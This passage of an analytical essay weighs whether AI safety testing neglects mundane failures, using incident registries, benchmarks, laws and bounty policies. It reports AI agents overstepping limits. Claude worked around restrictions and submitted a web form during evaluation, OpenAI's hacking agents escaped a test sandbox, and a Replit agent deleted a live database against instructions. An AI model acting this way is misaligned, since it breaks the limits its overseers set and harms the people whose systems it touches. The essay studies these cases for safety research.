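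Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI's agents showed a far more serious form of the same tendency. The police form seems to fit this explanation less well, because Claude faced no obvious obstacle. Its task involved using random live websites, and there was apparently no effective rule against submitting what it wrote. A test of hacking ability would not have revealed this behaviour, since filling in a web form takes no hacking skill.

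Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations while it checks its security and monitoring, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But OpenAI had intended its hacking tests to run without internet access, and Anthropic had told Claude it had none, so someone has to keep testing whether the connection is closed, including through any service the model can still reach.

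## What large incident collections show

A single leak or break-in can show how a failure happens, but not how often such failures occur. Several groups have collected hundreds or thousands of AI incidents and sorted them by type. Their results differ widely, largely because they used different sources. Vulnerability databases mostly contain software flaws, while collections built from news reports contain many cases of deepfake scams and offensive content.

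### Why a count is not a rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often that use leads to harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. Roughly,

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

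If the count doubles, any of the three could have changed.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mainly from news articles, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that chatbots handled about 2.4 million such conversations badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share handled badly fell from 60% to about a third. The exact figures are doubtful because the calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

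The same method failed for cyberattacks because attackers don't announce their failed attempts. Without that data, Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling. Anyone comparing stolen credentials with jailbreaks would have the same difficulty.

Reporting also favours some harms over others. A chatbot that shocks an English-speaking user is likely to end up in a database, but slow or diffuse harm usually goes unrecorded. An exposed log store may go unnoticed for months, and the company that eventually secures it may tell nobody. News-based collections therefore probably understate failures in integration pathways, though nobody knows by how much.

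New reporting laws may not correct this. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of frontier developers, which leaves out most companies that build products on other developers' models. The laws cover catastrophic harm, loss of control and security breaches. Some mundane failures could count as security breaches, but the laws don't require anyone to publish the reports.

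Even databases with similar aims find different incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, compared entries with "agent" in the title in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, another public repository. One had 16 and the other 20, but only six appeared in both, making 30 different incidents. If the two databases had found their cases independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about

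$$\frac{20 \times 16}{6} \approx 53$$

so both would have missed about 23. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true total is probably higher, because both databases rely heavily on published reports and are likely to miss the same incidents. With only six shared cases, it is a very rough estimate anyway.

### Failures with no attacker

The collection that comes closest to the critics' concern covers AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. Each had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, delegated authority or the way an AI product handles data. They recorded how each case became public separately from whether it caused realised harm:

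| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed with no adversary involved | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a weakness | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

EchoLeak counts as demonstrated because no customer is known to have been harmed by it. A failure at Replit, a coding platform, counts as realised because its agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

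The harmful share (184 cases, or 38%) is a very poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how many researchers' findings the registry includes. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. A single research website supplied 75 of these, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding them would raise the harmful share of this group from 24% to 31%.

Similar caution is needed before treating the 87 harmful cases out of 92 with no adversary as strong support for the critics. An agent's mistake usually becomes public because it did some damage, while people rarely report one that they caught in time. The registry also covers physical machines that act on their own. Subtracting one of its groups from another shows that 44 of the 92 failures didn't involve generative AI. In 38 of the others, a generative AI agent took the action, and 34 of those caused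 harm.

Generative AI agents caused realised harm in 81 records, and 34 of these (42%) involved no adversary. A test that always includes an adversary would not cover such failures, however many cases it had.

InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection published in 2024, is a test of this kind. It combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to the registry's 12 surfaces and found that they covered three: 434 cases resemble office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None cover memory stores, plugins or multi-agent systems.

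InjecAgent was designed to measure only prompt injection, so it should not be treated as a general safety test. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a customer's database by mistake. The wider field has a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that even the more elaborate ones were mostly "attack snapshots". None systematically measured how an agent's safety declines over a long interaction, and only two weighted failures by severity.

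The registry can't show whether mundane failures do more harm than jailbreaks, because Kumar and colleagues left out ordinary text jailbreaks. They also counted each campaign once, so a theft like Drift's, with hundreds of victims, would count the same as one deleted database. They say that the registry does not estimate how often agents fail. They disclose that their employer sells agent security products, which gives it an interest in showing that existing tests are incomplete.

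The choice of cases matters even more in an engineering study. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 failures in systems with at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components. Only 21% began where the model generates its answer, and the rest began in retrieval, tools, coordination or the connections between components. This supports the critics less than it may seem to, because Paul and Nandy deliberately chose systems with many connections that could fail. Most of the faults were also ordinary reliability problems, such as outdated search indexes and slow responses. Injected text and misuse of tool permissions each accounted for 4%.

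In 51% of the cases, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong results. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If the people running a system need days to notice such failures, journalists are unlikely to hear about many of them.

### Security experts and the vulnerability record

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares a survey of about 29 practitioners with a collection of 7,714 incidents. Lambros and Wilson both help to lead the OWASP project. Of the 6,639 incidents they could label, 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases and only 342 from AIAAIC.

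The two rankings agreed only weakly. On a scale called Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.20. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. The largest disagreements were these, out of 20 candidate risks:

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents | Plausible range for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
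| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Poisoning an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Attacks on the interface between models and tools | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Use of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

These experts ranked memory and tool interfaces well above their place in the incident record. If the critics were right, we would expect experts to rank such integration pathways too low. The experts also put disclosure of sensitive information, the category closest to leaked logs and mailboxes, near the top, and it was near the top of the incident record too. However, they were ranking security risks in applications, so the survey doesn't show how a developer's safety team would weigh a leaking log against a biological weapon.

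Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low among incidents because defences stop many attacks, and that the memory and tool risks are too new to have produced many recorded incidents. Publicity could also explain some of the difference, since Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that practitioners' votes may reflect their recent reading. The comparison can't show how much each explanation contributes.

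The incident ranking is not reliable enough to correct the experts. Language models sorted the cases into categories that overlap, so a deepfake of a politician could reasonably go into any of three. For 16 of the 20 risks, Lambros and Wilson had not measured what share of AIAAIC-type cases the models would find, so they assumed about 1% and scaled up the results accordingly. One of them created the answer key by checking 1,200 cases alone, and overruled the models' consensus on 553.

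Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because the list kept its order when four other language models relabelled the incidents. But this test shows at most that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which model labels the incidents, not that the practitioners were right. The combined ranking also gives the survey three times the weight of the incident data, which makes it hard for the data to outweigh the survey.

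### What companies ask outsiders to report

Companies use disclosure policies to tell outside researchers which flaws they want reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically.

Vendors' policies were much more likely to accept reports of mundane flaws than of jailbreaks. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted such reports, as did all eight that mentioned faults in authorisation. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it, compared with three of 11 for jailbreaks and one of seven for hallucinations.

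This is the opposite of what a simple prestige explanation would predict. Google excluded jailbreaks for practical reasons: each affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be impossible. A data leak can harm other customers, and engineers usually know how to fix it.

The rewards don't show a general preference for fashionable flaws either. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional ones, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000, so biology jailbreaks may since have become an exception.

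Bug bounties, however, are part of conventional security testing. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may have a safety team working on them, and eight vendors, including OpenAI, took reports of AI problems through a separate channel that paid no reward. Like the security certifications in the AI Agent Index, the bounty policies support the view that somebody deals with mundane flaws, but they don't show that AI safety evaluators do.

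Piao and colleagues also examined 260 papers from security conferences and 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database up to the end of 2024. More than half of the papers dealt with technical attacks such as poisoning training data or copying a model, but most of the incidents were of other kinds. The largest group, at 41% of incidents, was discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. Piao and colleagues write that most public incidents concern content safety, but this figure is short of a majority. Privacy breaches made up 11%.

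More of the recorded harm came from what AI systems showed or told people, which counts against the claim that the worst neglect is in connectors and logs. This evidence is weak, because Piao and colleagues warn that misinformation attracts news coverage, while companies may fix technical flaws quietly or never notice the attacker. It also doesn't justify the attention that biological weapons and loss of control receive. Discrimination and false information appear in the chat window, but most of the safety pages in large developers' system cards cover other dangers.

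### Model cards and company filings

Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can attach a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks. Of those 64,116 sections, 52,983 still contained the default template asking the developer to fill them in.

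Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers described with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use, mainly fraud and manipulation, made up 22% of the incidents but 4% of developers' mentions of risk. Leaks of private information made up 7% of incidents, and attacks on the security of AI systems about 1%.

That 1% would weaken the critics' case if the database covered security breaches well. It may not, because an editor has to decide whether a theft like Drift's counts as an AI incident when the intruder never needed the model. The cards are also weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic test their models, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face. Scams are neither a prestigious danger nor a fault in a connector, so a debate limited to those two groups can leave out one of the most common harms on record.

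*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three databases with the risks companies disclose to investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, neither report disclosed that type of risk. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

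Their filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, including errors, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose what could cost them money, which is what the rules require. This gives some support to the idea that liability explains which risks companies discuss, but filings are not safety evaluations. A company could test thoroughly for a risk and still decide that investors don't need to hear about it.

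The study also shows how much one selection step can change the result. Malicious use made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, while failures of the AI system itself rose from 13% to 30%. Scammers often use a tool that nobody identifies, which leaves researchers no company filings to check. The matched group also excludes OpenAI because it was privately held, although it appeared in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent.

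### Missing causes

To decide whether testers neglected a pathway, an investigator has to know what failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public databases rarely contain the necessary activity logs, details of the agent's tools, and written reasoning from the agent. Companies have these records but often consider them too sensitive to share.

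The Agent Incident Registry has the same gap. The extent of the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked. If an agent deletes a database, the model may have misread its instructions, or someone may have given it permissions it never needed. These faults need different tests, but a news report could describe both in the same words. METR's researchers could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail only because OpenAI let them read the agents' transcripts.

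The collections differ in what they can and can't show:

| Collection | Main sources | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 public disclosures about agents | Kinds of failure that attack-only tests leave out | How often agents fail, or whether jailbreaks do more harm |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 engineering reports on systems with several components | How faults spread between components and go unnoticed | How common such faults are across all AI products |
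| Lambros and Wilson | 7,714 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities | Where practitioners' priorities differ from published flaws | Which ranking is right, or how much harm each flaw caused |
| Piao and colleagues | 264 vendors' policies, 320 incidents and 260 papers | Which flaws companies want outsiders to report | What companies test internally |
| Rao and colleagues | About 460,000 model cards and 869 incidents, mostly from news | Which reported harms developers seldom mention | What the largest developers test |
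| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents and the companies' financial filings | Which AI risks companies disclose to investors | Which risks they test for, or what happens at private companies |

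## Whether the concentration is justified

Anthropic and OpenAI devote most of the safety pages in their system cards to a few dangers. Prestige could explain that, but so could laws, the difficulty of measuring other harms, the terms on which outsiders get access, and academic incentives. The cause doesn't settle whether the concentration is a mistake, because developers could have poor motives and still divide their effort sensibly.

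### Laws that name the dangers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each, they must set measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. CSET explains that signatories should also look for other systemic risks, but the Code lets them use other criteria for those risks where measurable levels aren't suitable.

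California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AI law archive AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of these risks, and may do so in a system card. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

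These duties are direct evidence for one cause of the concentration. SB 53 requires a large developer to report on catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, but not to publish anything about its log stores. A large loss isn't enough to bring an incident under the law either. The October 2026 theft from Binance was more than six times the $1 billion threshold, but people planned and directed it, so it probably wouldn't qualify even if the attackers had used a frontier model throughout. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, and the Drift breach fits that description.

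However, these laws can't have started the concentration. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Some of the drafters of the European rules also work in the field. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the evidence. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair, is a lead author of the study of social impact evaluations. It's normal for experts to help write technical rules, but it means the Code probably reflects priorities researchers already had.

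The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories agree to consider the software into which others may foreseeably build a model. Their tests should match how people will use the model, including its tools and any integrations the signatories know about, so testing only the bare model would fall short of what they agreed to. The Code also suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning.

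Developers' frameworks mostly cover only the named dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company could be searching more widely than its framework suggests.

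### Measurement, access and research incentives

Some of the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they test what they know how to measure, but this can't be the whole explanation, because companies have also cut back on reporting things they had already measured. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on energy use and emissions fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad. Another said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. In these cases public attention seems to have discouraged reporting, which counts against the idea that developers evaluate whatever is in the news.

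Ease of measurement doesn't explain biosecurity trials well either. Anthropic's chemistry trial needed ten people with PhDs as well as outside graders, and the company still has no number that marks either of its weapons thresholds. A developer that only wanted convenient scores would have stopped at jailbreak tests. Ease of measurement probably explains the popularity of jailbreak and prompt injection tests much better.

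There is good evidence that outside testers get limited access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers often get only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but not examine the model's internal workings. They also get little technical information and have days rather than weeks to finish. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. A rushed tester can miss a dangerous ability, but these testers were already looking for dangerous abilities. Limited access therefore explains why testing is shallow better than it explains why testing focuses on dangerous abilities.

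Access could still indirectly influence what people test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. A developer that does share private information can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An outsider who can reach only the public product will probably test the chat window, but neither paper measures how often access determines what people test.

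The explanation based on research incentives is more speculative. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, blame commercial pressure and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic futures. They argue for these causes without measuring them, and one of their figures weakens the commercial explanation. About 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation, but the share was only 6% for universities, which don't sell chatbots. The universities' low share may partly reflect their having less data about how people use chatbots.

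The same study allows a rough check on one form of prestige, recognition from other researchers. Papers on these neglected areas made up about 4% of the companies' papers and received about 4% of the citations, so on average they were cited as often as the rest. This suggests that they didn't bring less recognition, but it is weak evidence because a few popular papers could raise the average, many of the papers weren't about safety, and none of the areas was plugins or logs.

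### What is left for prestige

Direct evidence that prestige determines which dangers developers test for is hard to find. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones, and think popularity is the main reason. Popularity therefore seems to affect which models get tested, but a popular model could still get a thorough test of its data handling. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a biology jailbreak could reflect a desire for attention, genuine worry, or both.

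The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. Bengio's reasons for the narrower scope are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a UN panel, are working on the broader concerns. This doesn't rule out prestige as a motive, since people rarely say they chose a subject for its standing, but the stated reasons are sensible and would be enough on their own.

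Prestige therefore remains a conjectured explanation. The legal duties are on the public record. Interviews support measurement and business motives, but only for subjects such as bias and energy use.

### Severity, with invented numbers

The simplest defence of the concentration is that a catastrophe would do far more damage than a data leak, so it deserves more testing even if it is very unlikely. One can test this by multiplying the chance of each harm by its size, which gives an expected loss. All the numbers in this table are invented:

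| | Catastrophe | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 0.1% | 50% |
| Loss if it happens | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Share of the risk removed by one more day of testing | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected saving from that day | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

The catastrophe's expected loss is 20 times the leak's, which can easily justify testing for it more in total. But the next day of testing reduces expected loss by five times as much if testers spend it on the leak.

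This can happen because testers usually run the most informative tests first. Suppose the first day of work on the catastrophe removed 1% of the risk and so saved $10 million, compared with $0.5 million for a day on the leak. Testers should have switched to the leak once another day on the catastrophe would remove less than 0.05% of the risk, and so save less than $0.5 million. In the table, they have continued past that point.

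The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, another day spent on it would save $1 million and the ranking would reverse. Nobody knows the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack well enough to rule out a tenfold error. The calculation also treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a $100 million one, but societies might not recover from a catastrophe. If that makes it more than five times as bad as its dollar value suggests, the next day should also go to the catastrophe.

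So the example can't show that real developers spend their time badly, but it does show that a larger risk elsewhere isn't a sufficient reason to refuse one more day of work on logs. Developers could help by saying how much risk they are willing to accept, but all 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on this. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition.

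Some evidence suggests that even brief extra testing can find problems. A routine scan would have found DeepSeek's open database, and Redwood thinks a few hours' work would have revealed the fault in Anthropic's reward code. These would have been first checks, which are usually the most productive. But more biosecurity testing can still be useful. SecureBio needed only four days to find a weakness in a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then corrected it.

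Mundane failures can also be large. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated books used to train Claude. The failure was a decision about how to acquire data, which a lawyer would have been better placed to prevent than a safety tester. But the settlement exceeded the $1 billion in property damage that can make an incident catastrophic under California's law.

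### Leaving the rest to security teams

Another defence is that AI safety evaluators don't need to test everything because conventional security teams already handle credentials, databases and suppliers. Brundage and colleagues point out that making a model safer improves many products built on it at once, so specialists who can test models may do the most good by concentrating on them.

But some faults in AI products don't fit the usual security checks. The UK government wrote its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) because it thought AI differed enough from ordinary software to need its own rules. The code mentions data poisoning, prompt injection through outside content, and differences in how organisations manage data. This could mean that conventional testing had left a gap, or that the security profession was already adapting to fill it. Both are probably true, but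 the code is voluntary, and its existence doesn't show how many companies follow it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole system by one of its parts. They want auditors to examine information security, including theft of models and user data, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction to AI. The audits would also cover systems that a company uses only internally. This would combine the work of safety and security teams in one assessment, but it would still concentrate on frontier developers rather than the many smaller companies that build on their models.

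Dividing the work between security and safety teams works well for faults that would exist without a model, such as the intrusion into Salesloft's GitHub account. It works less well when a failure depends on both the model and the software around it. For example, a security tester might approve a permission because no employee would misuse it, while a safety tester finds that the model sometimes works around restrictions but never learns that the model has that permission. Both have done their jobs correctly, but nobody has tested the combination. Hiring more people for either team may not help unless someone is responsible for connecting their work.

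### Harm that can't be undone

A third defence is that developers can find and fix mundane flaws after release, while a catastrophe might be permanent. The EU Code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. Stelling and colleagues explain that this matters for testing because older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an AI-enabled biological weapon might not leave a chance to do the same. Brundage and colleagues note that strict oversight of other technologies often began only after major disasters.

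This is a good reason to test for catastrophes before there is any record of them. But acting early can entrench measures that don't work, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's plan to drop its test on DNA orders suggests that developers can at least abandon a measure once they doubt it.

The defence is weaker as a reason to leave mundane flaws until later. A patch closes the flaw but doesn't make leaked conversations private again. Fixing flaws after release also requires somebody to notice them, and three inference providers didn't know that thieves were taking customers' prompts until Dragos told them.

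Lorica more usefully suggests dividing systems by how much damage they can do before someone stops them. An assistant that only reads files, and whose mistakes are easy to correct, may need few controls. One that can spend money or change important records needs limits on its permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. By this standard, an office agent that could delete the only copy of a customer database deserves careful testing before release, even though nobody would call that a prestigious risk. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to test for some risks early, but not all of those risks are prestigious.

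### When a mundane flaw releases a headline danger

Testers often can't separate headline dangers from mundane flaws, though all three defences assume they can. A thief might need only an employee's credentials to steal a model's weights, and would then be free of its biology classifiers. In the Hugging Face incident, too, a badly isolated package service let a hacking test reach a real company. Lorica calls the weak isolation and disabled safeguards in that case "architecture and configuration decisions".

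Under the rules on catastrophic risk, some conventional security work is already part of preventing catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists poor infrastructure security as a possible source of systemic risk, and its signatories commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access. The California law in AGORA's archive requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and to report unauthorised access to weights if it results in death or injury.

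The overlap can change the earlier calculation a good deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on an intruder using stolen credentials, and that a day spent checking credentials makes that route 1% less likely to succeed. That day removes 0.1% of the catastrophic risk and saves $1 million, ten times as much as another day of testing for the catastrophe directly. On these numbers, even someone who cares only about catastrophes should want the credentials checked first. If the same day's work also removes 1% of the risk of a data leak, the total saving is $1.5 million.

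But this argument applies only to the pathways that could lead to a catastrophe. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because stealing the weaker model would add little danger. That exemption makes sense for preventing catastrophe, but it doesn't protect customers whose conversations are stored in the same company's logs. The children's chats that Bondu left open, for example, wouldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. Critics who rely on the overlap could get better protection for model weights and test sandboxes while the plugins and log stores they first complained about change little.
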